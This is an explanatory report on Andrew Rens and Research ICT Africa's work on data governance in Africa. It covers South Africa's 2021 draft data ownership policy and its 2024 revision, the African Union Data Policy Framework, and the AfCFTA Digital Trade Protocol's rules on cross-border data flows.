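# Andrew Rens on data governance frameworks for African countries

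## Andrew Rens, Research ICT Africa and the basics of data governance

Andrew Rens is a South African lawyer who researches data governance, artificial intelligence (AI) policy and intellectual property at Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town. Data governance means the laws, policies and institutions that determine who may collect, use, share and move data, and on what conditions. African governments now collect a great deal of data through national identity systems and compulsory SIM card registration. Many still lack structures to govern this data, according to Nanfuka's *How CIPESA Is Supporting Harmonised Data Governance in African Countries*, an account of training and drafting work by the Ugandan policy organisation CIPESA.

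Rens is the sole author of two recent papers on AI, a co-author of a third text, and part of the large team behind a submission to the United Nations. Research ICT Africa has also advised, as an institution, on a South African draft policy in 2021 and on the African Union's continental framework of 2022.

### Career

Rens studied law at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg and went into private practice as an attorney. According to his *Bio* (2005), published by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford, he then worked for South Africa's new agency for resolving labour disputes. He left the agency to teach and to litigate human rights cases at the Wits Law Clinic, whose clients are among the poorest people in the country. While there he completed a master's degree on intellectual property and the internet. He later taught telecommunications, broadcasting and media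 law at Wits, along with space and satellite law, and started its course in information technology law.

Rens spent much of the following decade working on copyright. His openDemocracy author profile lists him as the founding legal lead of Creative Commons South Africa, the local branch of a project that writes standard licences for authors who want others to copy and adapt their work. He was a fellow at Stanford from 2002 to 2009. In 2007 he became the first fellow of the Shuttleworth Foundation, a South African philanthropy, where he worked on open education, copyright reform and "access to knowledge", the effort to loosen intellectual property rules that keep people from learning materials. According to his Research ICT Africa biography, he was the foundation's chief counsel from 2010 until it closed in 2022. His doctorate, from Duke University in the United States, was on open copyright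 licences in education.

Rens, a lawyer who had spent years on copyright, came to AI regulation at American University's Internet Governance Lab in Washington. He also studied the Internet of Things there, meaning everyday objects with sensors and a network connection. *Who Is In Charge Here?*, one of his papers, argues in its abstract that connected cat feeders and traffic lights create security, safety and privacy problems that call for public policy, but that global intellectual property rules limit the solutions open to governments.

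Rens joined Research ICT Africa in 2020 as a senior research fellow. He first worked there on the regulation of the digital economy in southern Africa and the effect of AI on intellectual property, according to Research ICT Africa's *Ria welcomes Dr Andrew Rens as senior research fellow*. He still practises as an attorney and consults independently on technology regulation.

### Research ICT Africa

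Research ICT Africa has studied African digital policy for more than two decades. It surveys households about internet use and publishes research on prices, platforms, data and AI. It also advocates for policies under which data serves as a public good and people have equitable access to it, a commitment set out in its data programme statement, *Data policy and governance*.

Research ICT Africa usually contributes to policy-making through written submissions. When South Africa's communications minister published a draft data and cloud policy in April 2021, the institute held a webinar on it and sent comments to the department by the 1 June deadline. For the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, it began with a discussion paper. According to its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact*, the institute took comments by email and through forms in English and French,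 held a public seminar, and then revised the paper.

In 2021 the African Union Commission, the AU's executive arm, commissioned Research ICT Africa to support work on a continental data policy. According to the institute's *African Union Data Policy Framework*, its staff gave technical assistance to the task team that wrote the text and helped to prepare an implementation plan after adoption. The German development agency GIZ made this support possible through one of its programmes. In its Compact submission, the institute also lists GIZ as a donor, along with Canada's and Sweden's development agencies and the Gates Foundation, and states that the views are its own and not its donors'.

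### Texts and authorship

Rens alone wrote *Intellectual property policy for Just AI in Africa* (2025). Research ICT Africa's catalogue also credits him alone with *Who is responsible for agentic AI?*, a policy paper on AI systems that act on a user's behalf. Rens, Hlomani and Msipa wrote a shorter brief, *Clarifying copyright to enable AI research in Africa* (2023).

Research ICT Africa credits fifteen people, including Rens, for the Compact submission, with contributions from a sixteenth, and presents the views as those of the institute. The web page for its *Public interest submission to DCDT* (2021), the comments on South Africa's draft policy, lists no individual author. The acknowledgements in the African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* thank Research ICT Africa as an organisation. The institute says that Rens drafted its early submission on AI to the World Intellectual Property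 Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright.

| Text | Year | Authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Submission to WIPO on AI and intellectual property | 2020 or earlier | Institutional; Rens drafted it |
| Submission on South Africa's draft data and cloud policy | 2021 | Institutional; publication page names no individual |
| African Union Data Policy Framework | 2022 | African Union, with technical support from Research ICT Africa |
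| *Clarifying copyright to enable AI research in Africa* | 2023 | Rens with Hlomani and Msipa |
| Submission to the Global Digital Compact | 2023 | Institutional; Rens is one of fifteen people credited |
| *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* | 2025 | Rens alone |
| *Intellectual property policy for Just AI in Africa* | 2025 | Rens alone |

The texts that deal with data governance as a whole are all institutional, while the ones Rens signed alone concern AI and intellectual property. This makes it harder to know what he himself thinks about data governance. His place on the Compact team shows that he took part in the work, but not which paragraphs he wrote or whether he would personally defend every recommendation.

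### Basic terms

Personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as a clinic's note that a particular patient has tuberculosis. Non-personal data, such as a month of rainfall readings or the number of tuberculosis cases in a province, identifies nobody. The line between them can shift. If only one person in a village has a rare disease, a table of diagnoses by village may identify that person even without a name. Research ICT Africa noted in *Data trusts to support participatory data governance in South Africa?* (2022) that the AU framework covers both kinds of data.

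Data protection law limits how organisations process information about identifiable people and gives those people rights over it. Under such a law, a patient can ask a hospital for a copy of her file and demand that it correct a mistake. A public regulator, the data protection authority, enforces the law. Senegal's authority, for instance, handles requests from organisations that need its authorisation to process data, and allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026) reports that these requests rose between July and September 2026.

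A cross-border data flow is a transfer of data to another country, or access to data from another country. When a radiologist in Nairobi opens a scan on a server in Johannesburg, data has crossed a border even though the file stays in Johannesburg. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Cross-Border Data Flows in Africa* treats these flows as critical to trade and to African companies' access to foreign markets.

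Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country. Melusi Simelane, a civic rights programme manager at the Southern Africa Litigation Centre, writes in the Mail & Guardian's *Africa's data, the new sovereignty frontier* (2026) that countries including Russia, India and Vietnam passed localisation laws after Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by the United States in 2013. He says these laws made American companies keep citizens' data on local servers.

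Data sovereignty is the broader concept of a state's claim to authority over data connected with its territory or people. Simelane defines it as the principle that data falls under the law of the place where it is collected. A state can make that claim without requiring localisation. Togo requires prior authorisation for transfers of data outside ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, and its regulator wants sensitive government data stored in Togo or another African country it trusts, according to allAfrica's *Afrique de l'Ouest* (2026). A Togolese ministry could meet that aim with a server in Senegal. Sovereignty also does not make the state the owner of the data.

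### One set of hospital records, four kinds of law

Suppose a large private hospital group in Johannesburg holds the names, diagnoses, test results, scans and specialists' reports of several million patients. A foreign company offers to pay for a copy of these records, which it will use to develop diagnostic software.

Because the patients are identifiable, data protection law applies. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) puts health information in a special category with stricter rules. The hospital group needs a lawful ground for sharing the records, must keep them secure, and must satisfy a further test before it sends them abroad. These rules are meant to prevent harms like the one that opens Phumezo Ntlatywa's allAfrica analysis, *South Africa's Privacy Laws Are Evolving* (2026), in which people find their medical records or identity details exposed online. POPIA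 gives people rights over their information but does not address who owns the records, as TechCentral points out in introducing an interview with the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar.

Copyright protects the way someone has expressed or compiled information, but not the facts themselves, so nobody holds copyright in a blood pressure reading. South African copyright law treats a specialist's four-page report as a literary work, and it can also protect a compilation of data on a computer. The software company may therefore need a licence from the copyright holder, even if every patient has agreed to the transfer. It also needs a lawful ground under POPIA, which a copyright licence does not provide.

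Trade law may also apply because the buyer is abroad. Governments can promise one another in a trade agreement not to block certain data transfers, and such a promise would limit the conditions that South Africa could later put on this one. For this reason, *Cross Border Data Flows in Africa* (2024), a report from CIPIT, an intellectual property and technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, has a chapter on trade agreements, including Kenya's with the United Kingdom. Governments also negotiate over health data separately, and Simelane wants closer scrutiny of the health agreements that the United States has signed with several African countries because he sees them as a threat to African control of data.

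Competition law applies if the hospital group is dominant in its market. If the group sold the records to one software company and refused every rival, the country's Competition Commission could examine whether the refusal shuts competitors out. Competition law can then conflict with privacy law, because the obvious remedy for an unfair refusal is to make the group share the records more widely, which would worry a privacy regulator. In its 2021 submission, Research ICT Africa asked for continual coordination with both the Competition Commission and the Information Regulator, South Africa's data protection authority.

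The group could try to simplify matters by removing everything that identifies a patient, though this often fails with detailed medical histories. If it works, POPIA no longer applies, but copyright, trade and competition law still do.

### The African legal setting

National data protection laws have spread quickly. Data Protection Africa's *Mapping the progress (and delays) for data protection in Africa* counted them in 36 of 55 African countries in January 2024. By April 2026, CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* put the number at 44, with authorities operating in 37 countries. The digital payments company Yellow Card counted 45 laws and 39 authorities the same month, as reported in WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026). Counts can differ slightly depending on what qualifies as a general law and when an authority is considered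 operational. By either count, several countries have a law but no functioning regulator.

Some of the regulators that function have begun to punish offenders. WeeTracker cites Uganda's first criminal conviction under its data law, in July 2025, which sent a director of a digital lender to prison for using personal data without consent. Nigeria's regulator fined the pay-television company MultiChoice 500,000 dollars for privacy violations.

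South Africa's Parliament passed POPIA in 2013, but most of the Act took effect only in July 2020, and organisations then had a year to comply. The Act sets eight conditions for lawful processing. Among other things, an organisation must collect information for a specific purpose, keep it accurate and secure, and let people see and correct what it holds about them. Unusually, the Act can protect companies as well as people. It does not require organisations to keep data in South Africa. They may send personal information abroad if a law, a contract or binding company rules protect it adequately there, or on certain other grounds, such as the consent of the person concerned.

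The continental treaty is the African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention because AU leaders adopted it in Malabo, the capital of Equatorial Guinea, in 2014. It also covers electronic commerce and cybercrime. Its data protection rules require states to set up national authorities, and they include the principle of data minimisation, which means collecting no more data than the purpose needs. The convention applies an adequacy test to transfers outside Africa, allowing them only if the receiving country protects personal data well enough.

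The convention needed fifteen ratifications to enter into force and did not get them until 2023. By then the AU's Executive Council had already endorsed the data policy framework, which is non-binding guidance. The convention binds only the states that have ratified it, and Simelane lists many obstacles to implementing it, including small budgets, weak legal systems and a shortage of skilled staff. Digital Watch's *African approaches to Cross-border Data Flows (GIZ)* reports that Linda Bonyo, a speaker at the GIZ session, questioned the convention's relevance. African countries take different approaches to data transfers, and a company that operates in several of them has to work with all the differences.

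## South Africa's 2021 draft policy and whether a state can own data

On 1 April 2021 South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft policy that would have made data generated in the country the property of South Africa. The department gave the public 30 days to comment, then extended the deadline. It had received more than 17,000 submissions by the time it called a colloquium on the draft, according to the minister's opening speech (Ndabeni-Abrahams, in *Data and Cloud Policy Virtual Colloquim*).

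### What the draft proposed

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft National Policy on Data and Cloud* (2021) defined data as electronic representations of information in any form. Read literally, the ownership clause therefore covered everything from a bank's transaction logs to a farmer's photographs, regardless of where the technology company involved was based.

Other clauses made narrower claims. Government would act as trustee for government data only. It would co-own data generated from South Africa's natural resources, such as a geological survey, with the private companies that had paid for it. Ownership of personal information would follow POPIA, which does not address ownership. The department admitted that it was unclear how intellectual property rights would apply to data from intellectual work, and left this to other agencies. It did not explain how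 these clauses fitted with the general clause, under which South Africa would already own all data generated in the country and would not need to claim a share of a mining company's survey.

Under the draft, organisations would also have to process and store data classed as "critical information infrastructure" inside the country. They could send citizens' data abroad if they complied with POPIA, but a copy had to stay in South Africa for law enforcement.

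The department planned a state-run computing centre that would combine existing publicly funded data centres, with two replicas as backup. It would offer cloud services (storage and processing over a network) to government bodies, universities, civil society organisations and South African businesses. A new state company, formed from the networks of two state-owned enterprises, would connect it to other public data centres.

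### The government's reasons

The department was worried about foreign control. It wrote that very large technology companies in a few countries had the capacity to turn data into knowledge. Data generated in Africa was mostly stored abroad, and international companies owned the local storage facilities. Companies also offered free services in exchange for users' data, which they sold worldwide for advertising. Some did business in South Africa without an office there, which made them hard to tax.

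It also aimed to help South Africans benefit from the data. Small businesses could not afford large systems for storing and processing it. Government departments kept records in separate systems, so officials could not combine the records to plan the economy or manage disease.

*Open Science and Its Enemies* (2023), a critical commentary from the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard's health law centre, traces the proposal to a fear that foreign entities would export valuable data in bulk and give nothing of equal value in return. It compares such exports to colonial exploitation, but calls state ownership of all data a radical idea.

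### Research ICT Africa's reply

Research ICT Africa raised eight concerns in its submission. The submission's publication page names no individual author, so the arguments can be attributed to the institute but not to Rens.

According to the institute, describing data as infrastructure seems to have led the department to the "questionable claim" that data can have a legal owner. Infrastructure such as a dam or a fibre cable has an owner, who can decide who uses it and what they pay. Malinga (2021), in *Several flaws in SA's draft data and cloud policy, say experts*, reports a related objection from speakers at the institute's webinar on the draft, who questioned why the government treated data as infrastructure for production when it is an input. The institute's account explains how the department may have reached its claim but does not refute it, since a government could stop calling data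 infrastructure and still claim to own it.

The argument about value is stronger. Research ICT Africa said the department expected to get value from data by excluding others, but that value comes from processing and transferring data. A bus company's location records are worth little in a locked database. If the city combines them with roadworks and weather reports, passengers can plan their journeys and engineers can see where buses get stuck. The department had partly accepted this, since it also wrote that data generates value after processing and that the benefits depend on wide access.

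However, excluding others from data can be very profitable for an individual company. The department quoted a paper in which South Africa's Competition Commission argues that accumulating big data can give a company market power and a durable advantage. The institute's premise is therefore more convincing about data's value to a whole economy than about one company's profits. A government that wants widespread benefits gains little by becoming another exclusive holder of data.

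Research ICT Africa also objected that the department had confused the need for infrastructure with the need for data. A health researcher may need complete records in a consistent format, which a new server does not provide. The department was right that small firms lacked computing power, but more computing power would not give them useful data to process.

The institute's remaining premise was that personal data has different requirements from other data. For example, consent makes sense for a patient's file but not for rainfall readings. The draft defined non-personal data separately, but its general ownership clause made no distinction between the two. Research ICT Africa asked for a policy that began with a more detailed account of the types of data and their value.

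The institute made several proposals of its own:

- **Open data:** The government should make its national open data strategy the first priority. Open data is data that anyone may use and republish, subject to privacy and security. The institute praised this part of the draft.
- **Portability:** The policy should require data portability more strongly. Portability lets people obtain the data a company holds about them in a usable format and take it elsewhere. It can weaken a dominant company's hold on its customers without making the state an owner.
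- **Skills:** The government should increase funding for data-intensive university research and train public servants, including in personal data protection.
- **Regulators:** The department had proposed a review aimed at creating a single data regulator that would report to its own minister. The institute questioned whether such a broad policy was within the department's remit, hence its request for coordination with the privacy and competition regulators.
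- **Local innovation:** The policy should consider regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed.

It also wanted the draft's proposed advisory council to give people outside government a part in data governance, as a matter of data justice.

### The economic case for and against localisation

Localisation has some plausible benefits. Police may find it easier to obtain evidence from a server in Pretoria than from one in Dublin. New data centres bring investment, and the draft would have required multinational companies that built them to provide for skills and technology transfer. A state cloud might have given small firms computing power they could not otherwise afford.

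Research ICT Africa argued that localisation would directly burden local innovators. Under the draft, for example, a Durban start-up running its app on a cheap foreign cloud service would have had to pay for a second copy of its customers' data in South Africa, keep the two copies consistent and secure both. A multinational with its own data centre in Johannesburg could have complied at much lower cost. The rule might therefore have hurt the small firms that the department wanted to help.

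The business organisation Sakeliga also objected to the cost of duplicate storage and called the ownership clause "data nationalisation", according to Politicsweb's *Government's proposed cloud policy and data nationalisation is a threat*. Other critics feared the draft would discourage foreign investment in data centres, as noted in Research ICT Africa's *What are the implications of South Africa's Draft National Data and Cloud* (2021).

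The draft contains no estimate of what the extra storage would cost, so it is hard to weigh these costs against the benefits. Localisation also has a more basic problem as a remedy for foreign control. The department itself observed that most data centres in South Africa had foreign owners, so a rule requiring local storage could have sent these companies more business. Research ICT Africa preferred to attract hosting and processing work to South Africa through trade with the European Union and the African Continental Free Trade Area.

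### Why data differs from land and minerals

Comparing data exports to raw material exports is misleading because a country can still use data it has sent abroad. Only one company can smelt a given tonne of platinum ore, but a hospital that sends a million scans to a foreign software company still has them.

The country may still get a poor price for the data, or lose the advantage of being the only one to have it. Patients lose privacy, and nobody can be sure of retrieving every copy. A government can address these harms by setting conditions on transfers.

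Whether data can have an owner depends on what the law treats as property. The ease of copying data does not alone settle the question, because books are also easy to copy and the law still gives authors exclusive rights over their texts.

### Nwauche and public custodianship

The legal scholar Enyinna Nwauche connects the ownership clause to South Africa's policy on natural resources. South African law makes the state the custodian of minerals and the public trustee of water. The state grants rights to mine or use these resources and is supposed to act for the public's benefit. Nwauche suggests reading the proposed ownership of data similarly, as a claim to room to regulate the digital economy.

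This generous reading fits the department's statement that data must serve the common good of everyone living in South Africa, but is harder to square with the wording of the ownership clause. That clause called data "property", and the draft made government a trustee only for government data.

Nwauche argues that state ownership of data is inconsistent with regulatory oversight because data has many dimensions and is constitutional property. South Africa's Constitution forbids arbitrary deprivation of property and requires compensation for expropriation. If these protections cover data, the government cannot simply declare that a company's records belong to the country. Nwauche would instead balance citizens' rights, including privacy, against companies' intellectual property and confidential information.

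### Thaldar on owning a file

Thaldar (2025), in *Ownership of Personal Information?*, starts from the ordinary tests of South African property law. A thing can have an owner if it exists outside the human body, is useful and valuable, and people can control it. He compares information to water. A person can own a bottle of water but not the ocean, because nobody can control the ocean. Similarly, a person can own a particular computer file recording that a woman has diabetes, but not the fact itself.

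The first person to control a new file with the intention of owning it becomes its owner. Different people can own different copies. The patient's privacy rights limit what an owner may do with the file but do not make her the owner. Thaldar argues that people who infer ownership from a right to delete or correct information confuse cause and effect, because such rights can exist without ownership.

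South African courts have not settled the matter. In a 2017 case before the Constitutional Court, the Black Sash Trust asked for a declaration that the state's social grants agency owned the personal information of grant recipients. The trust feared that the private company paying the grants would misuse the information. The Information Regulator replied that the recipients owned the information. The trust withdrew its request, so the court did not rule on the question.

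Two later decisions of the Johannesburg High Court differ on whether information can be property. In 2020 the court held that members of Discovery's Vitality health rewards programme could use their Vitality status to get rebates from a rival insurer. It also treated the health information that Discovery had collected from them as the company's proprietary information. In 2023, in a case about business records that a former adviser had allegedly leaked to journalists, the court relied on a 1993 judgment that information is not property. Thaldar considers the 2023 decision wrong and inconsistent with more recent cases.

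Thaldar also relies on the Cybercrimes Act of 2020, which provides that theft can include incorporeal property. He concludes that personal information can be owned, since only something that has an owner can be stolen. This inference is weaker than the rest of his argument because the provision could refer to other intangible things, such as money in a bank account.

If Thaldar is right, the state can own the files its agencies create, but it has no general claim to files that others create. His theory also implies that a foreign platform that records how South Africans use its service would normally own the resulting files, which the department would have disliked.

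The critics reject state ownership for nearly opposite reasons. Research ICT Africa doubts that data can have a legal owner, and if it can't, the ownership clause has no legal effect. Nwauche and Thaldar think that property rights in data exist and that many of them belong to private parties, whose property the clause would take.

### Regulating data without owning it

A state can regulate data that it does not own. Thaldar points out that car owners must obey the rules of the road even though the government does not own their cars. POPIA already restricts what companies may do with personal information, without making the state its owner. Tax law can raise revenue from foreign platforms, competition law can deal with a dominant company that refuses to share data, and a court can order a company to produce evidence.

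Ownership would add the power to license data and keep the proceeds. It would not make foreign companies easier to police, since a regulator that cannot reach a company with no local office would have the same trouble enforcing a property claim. If Nwauche is right about constitutional property, regulation would have limits too, because a law that forced companies to hand over valuable data would also need a strong justification.

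Daily Maverick (2021) reported a related criticism that the draft mainly strengthened the state's rights over data, whereas most governments have focused on enforcing individual rights.

### The policy adopted in 2024

The department published the final *National Policy on Data and Cloud* on 31 May 2024. It dropped the general ownership clause and the requirement to keep local copies, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's guide *Key Data & Cybersecurity Laws*.

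| Issue | Draft of April 2021 | Policy of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Data generated in South Africa is the country's property | General claim dropped |
| Local storage | Critical information, plus copies of citizens' data sent abroad | Only government data concerning national security and sovereignty |
| Computing | New state-run centre with two replicas | State agency obtains cloud services from industry |
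| Open data | National strategy | National framework |
| Portability | Future rules under the open data strategy | Cloud providers must disclose costs and technical implications |

The department said it had abandoned its plan for state-run computing because data centres might cost too much to build and run, and could become "white elephants". They also need scarce technical staff and a lot of electricity, which South Africa has struggled to supply. Government departments must now consider cloud services first when they buy new technology.

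Several changes match what Research ICT Africa had requested. The policy treats cross-border data flows as important to business and calls for data-sharing agreements that support the African Continental Free Trade Area. There were more than 17,000 submissions, so nobody can credit these changes to the institute alone. The department did less on portability than the institute wanted, because telling customers the cost of leaving a provider does not reduce that cost.

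The department remained interested in private data. The policy states that companies "shall make data available for development purposes", subject to data protection law, and promises a framework for doing so. The remaining localisation rule covers government data with content on "national security and sovereignty", and officials could interpret sovereignty broadly enough to keep a wide range of records inside the country.

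## The African Union framework and the movement of data across borders

While South Africa was revising its draft policy, the AU was writing a data policy for the whole continent. The AU Framework contains two arguments that Research ICT Africa had made about the South African draft: that data gains value from processing and sharing, and that duplicate storage burdens local companies.

### How the AU wrote the Framework

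In February 2020 the AU's Executive Council told the AU Commission to prepare a continental data policy. The Commission brought in Research ICT Africa the following year. Vellum's *Data Policy Framework for Africa* (2021), a notice from a Kenyan law firm, reports that Research ICT Africa held a consultation meeting on 29 July 2021 and accepted submissions until 2 August, four days later.

A Commission task force oversaw the text, and the World Bank, the UN trade body UNCTAD, the European Union, the mobile operators' association GSMA and the network of African data protection authorities contributed to it. The Executive Council endorsed the Framework in February 2022, and the AU released it that July, according to King'ori, Quee and Dorwart in *The African Union's Data Policy Framework*.

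The Framework's acknowledgements name 27 people but not Rens, and Research ICT Africa's account of the project names no staff. No source documents a personal role for Rens, so the Framework is not evidence of his views.

### What the Framework asks of states

The AU wants each country's data regulator to begin by issuing guidelines on categories of data, because the category determines which rules apply. For example, children's records need stricter handling than bus timetables, and a company has to know which of its files count as personal data.

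Data protection authorities should be independent and properly funded. The African Union recommends giving them power to inspect premises, ban processing and suspend transfers to countries without adequate protection. It also wants governments to obey the same data protection rules as companies.

Public bodies should produce data to open standards, meaning published formats that any software can read, even when they have not decided to release it. Converting old files later is expensive. The AU supports portability too, and extends it to the non-personal data of businesses that want to change cloud providers. It concedes that the benefits for competition remain unproven, and that one person's exported file may contain information about other people.

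Competition, trade and tax authorities should coordinate their work on data. Opening a market to foreign digital services can bring in investment but also strengthen companies that are already dominant. Concentration is also a security risk, because one successful attack on a dominant company can expose the records of most of a country's population. The AU therefore wants competition authorities to consider privacy and security alongside prices.

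For cross-border data flows, the Framework compares three models:

- **Open transfers:** Governments require few approvals in advance and companies largely set their own standards, as in the United States. Data moves easily, but nothing guarantees a minimum level of protection.
- **Conditional transfers:** Data can leave once certain safeguards are in place, as under the European Union's data protection regulation. People have stronger rights, and companies have more paperwork.
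- **Limited transfers:** The government must approve transfers and often requires local storage, as in China and Russia.

The AU does not formally choose among these models, but its recommendations of minimum standards, reciprocity and adequacy amount to the conditional model. A practical weakness of adequacy is that each national authority decides for itself which countries protect data well enough, so two authorities can reach opposite conclusions about the same country. If all 37 authorities that CIPIT counted in April 2026 had to assess one another's countries, they would need to make 1,332 decisions.

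The African Union proposed common criteria for adequacy and a continental mechanism for cross-border data flows. It left the design of the mechanism and the choice of a body to run it for later.

### Intellectual property and AI

According to the Framework, no recognised property right protects raw data. Copyright, patents, trade secrets and the European Union's special right in databases may restrict some uses of data, but none makes anyone the owner of the data itself. The AU is concerned that companies will rely on these uncertain claims to block useful data flows or weaken data protection.

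It therefore recommends that copyright in a database cover only a human author's original selection and arrangement, not the data itself. Intellectual property rights should not give anyone control of personal data, and competition law should limit those rights in other cases. The AU asked negotiators to consider including the same rules in the intellectual property chapter of the African Continental Free Trade Area.

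Under these rules, a company that spent a year collecting rainfall readings and listed them by date could not use copyright to stop a rival from copying the list. This would help researchers and start-ups but weaken the incentive to collect the readings, the problem the European database right was meant to solve. The company would have to protect its investment through contracts or secrecy.

The Framework's use of case law is less convincing. It cites the South African dispute between Discovery and a rival insurer as authority that personal data is "owned" by the person it describes. Thaldar, however, reads the same judgment as favouring the company, so the case is weak support for a continental rule.

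The Framework deals with AI training only briefly, and the AU took up AI more fully in a later strategy. The Framework suggests adapting intellectual property law so that AI systems can use data. It also recommends that states word restrictions on data processing clearly and narrowly, so that they do not obstruct low-risk processing that may be needed to train AI, but it does not define "low-risk". Processing health records would be hard to count as low-risk, since the AU lists them among the kinds of data that may warrant special treatment. Removing names from the records may not be enough to change that, because the AU warns that better mathematics and faster computers can make anonymous data identifiable again.

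### Free flow and sovereignty

In the foreword, Amani Abou-Zeid, then the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, promises a free and secure flow of data across the continent. She also promises to "preserve states' sovereignty and ownership". If states owned data in the sense of South Africa's 2021 draft, any state could refuse to let its data leave, and the two promises would conflict.

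The detailed provisions avoid much of this conflict by treating sovereignty as the ability to govern. Under them, states should cooperate so that African countries can manage their own data and benefit from data flows. A government can exercise sovereignty by setting conditions on data transfers and agreeing with other governments on how to enforce them. The foreword's term "ownership" is undefined, and the provisions on intellectual property are evidence against reading it as a general property right.

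The AU is also sceptical of localisation. It wants governments to compare the costs and benefits, check for harm to human rights and specify which types of data they want to localise. Some countries do not have enough data centres to store everything locally. The AU adds that security depends on measures such as encryption and access controls, wherever the data is stored. It says some states "erroneously" describe protectionist storage rules as data sovereignty.

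However, the Framework also recognises states' right to make data rules that suit their own priorities and interests, including rules to stop outsiders from unfairly exploiting local markets. A government could defend almost any localisation rule on this basis. The AU does not say whether free flow or these interests take priority, or give any institution the job of deciding between them. The two aims can be reconciled for personal data, where adequacy provides a test, but the Framework has no comparable test for economic or security claims.

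### The Digital Trade Protocol

The AU's heads of state adopted the Digital Trade Protocol on 18 February 2024 as part of the agreement on the African Continental Free Trade Area. Unlike the Framework, the Protocol is a treaty, and it will bind the states that ratify it once it enters into force.

Article 20 of the African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade* requires states to allow data transfers, including transfers of personal data, that a person or company from a member state makes in the course of digital trade. A government can depart from this rule for a legitimate public policy objective or to protect essential security interests, but its measure must not discriminate arbitrarily, disguise a trade barrier or restrict transfers more than necessary. For example, a ban on sending any bank records abroad might be more restrictive than necessary if the central bank could get the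 records it needed just as quickly from a foreign server.

Article 22 applies the same approach to localisation. A state may not require a business from another member state to use local servers in order to trade in its territory, unless the same exceptions apply. It can still encourage companies to build and use data centres in Africa.

Article 24 bars governments from demanding a foreign company's source code (the instructions that programmers write), or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of entering the market. Regulators and courts can still ask for the code in an investigation. A separate annex lists public interest grounds for disclosure, including health, safety, deceptive practices and discrimination.

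The annex also requires a regulator to show that it can handle cybersecurity incidents, and denies access to any regulator that does not. Companies have good reason to want this safeguard, since a leak could destroy a trade secret. But the rule could leave the weakest regulators unable to examine the software that worries them most.

Article 20 is subject to an annex on data transfers. Heads of state adopted that annex and seven others on 16 February 2025, according to *Unlocking Data*, an analysis by the Kenyan law firm Oraro. The annex's text is therefore settled, but the Protocol needs 22 ratifications to enter into force and apparently did not have them by April 2026. Once it is in force, member states will have five years to align their laws.

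The African Union's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Annexes* (2025) set minimum standards for national data protection laws. A government should not restrict transfers to a member state whose data protection law meets these standards. It may restrict them if the other state has no data protection law "and" does not meet the standards. Neither clause covers a state that has a law but does not meet the standards. Read literally, the general rule would then require governments to allow transfers to that state unless another exception applied.

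The Framework sets a more demanding condition than the annex, that a state can enforce its standards in practice. The annex requires governments to fund their regulators only "to the extent of their capabilities", so a country with a good law and an almost idle regulator could satisfy it.

### Criticism of the Protocol

In *Trade, secrecy and loss*, Makumbirofa presents Research ICT Africa's criticism that the Protocol suffers from "policy and legal incoherence" and that governments negotiated it in secret. She applies the charge of incoherence to data flows, personal data, algorithmic transparency and most-favoured-nation treatment, which means giving one trading partner terms at least as good as those given to another. The presentation names only Makumbirofa, as its presenter, and no source confirms that Rens co-wrote the underlying paper, so this report does not attribute the criticisms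 to him.

The treaty texts somewhat support the charge of incoherence. The Protocol requires protection for the personal data of people "engaged in digital trade". A narrow reading would exclude a patient whose clinic sells her records, because she is not trading anything. The Framework has no such limit. It also calls for independent data protection authorities, while the Protocol only calls for states to try to establish an authority. The data transfer annex makes an authority compulsory and requires it to act impartially, but does not require it to be independent of government.

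The two instruments also differ on algorithms. The Framework lists transparency of certain essential algorithms as a consumer protection measure, while the Protocol treats algorithms as confidential by default, with exceptions for disclosure. More fundamentally, the AU wrote in 2022 that trade agreements alone were not the right instruments for governing cross-border data flows.

The incoherence is limited, though. The data transfer annex's article on "data for development" copies whole phrases on open standards and access for African researchers from the Framework. The AU Commission also prepared the *Guidelines for Integrating Data Provisions in The Protocol on Digital Trade* with help from data protection authorities. The main inconsistencies are in particular clauses, which governments could correct through amendments or the continental guidelines that the annex permits.

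The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer by amending the text. Research ICT Africa had held a public consultation on the Framework, which asks governments to make data rules through inclusive and transparent processes. The African School on Internet Governance records that participants at its November 2024 session in Addis Ababa called for the Protocol to match the Framework. Heads of state adopted the annexes three months later. Governments often negotiate trade agreements in private so they can offer concessions without alarming domestic lobbies. That reason is weaker for rules on personal data, which affect many people whom no industry represents.

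The main argument for the Protocol is scale. A payments company that operates in ten countries now has to satisfy ten sets of transfer rules, and a small company may not be able to afford the lawyers. Brookings' *Realizing Africa's digital trade potential under the AfCFTA* counts more than 1,000 digital finance companies in Africa in 2024, up from 450 in 2022, and describes a potential market of 1.5 billion people. A binding rule would also give these companies' governments a way to challenge localisation measures, which the Framework does not provide.

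Many Africans are not yet part of this market. *Implementing the AfCFTA's Digital Trade Protocol* (Stuart, 2024) puts internet penetration on the continent at 37%, with especially low access in rural areas. Large foreign companies may also gain, because the Protocol's definition of a business from a member state does not require African ownership. An American company's Kenyan subsidiary could qualify if it had substantial operations in Kenya.

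### An illustration: patient records from Zambia to Kenya

Suppose a private clinic in Lusaka wants to sell 10,000 named patient records to a company in Nairobi. The company will use them to train software that detects tuberculosis in X-rays.

National law binds both parties now. Zambia's Data Protection Act of 2021, as passed, requires organisations to store and process sensitive personal data, including health data, on servers in Zambia, so the clinic could not simply send the files. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 would apply to the company's work in Nairobi. It allows health data to be processed only under the responsibility of a healthcare provider or by someone with a legal duty of professional secrecy.

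The clinic could try to anonymise the records, or the company could train its software on a server in Lusaka and take only the finished model to Nairobi, provided nobody could extract patients' details from it.

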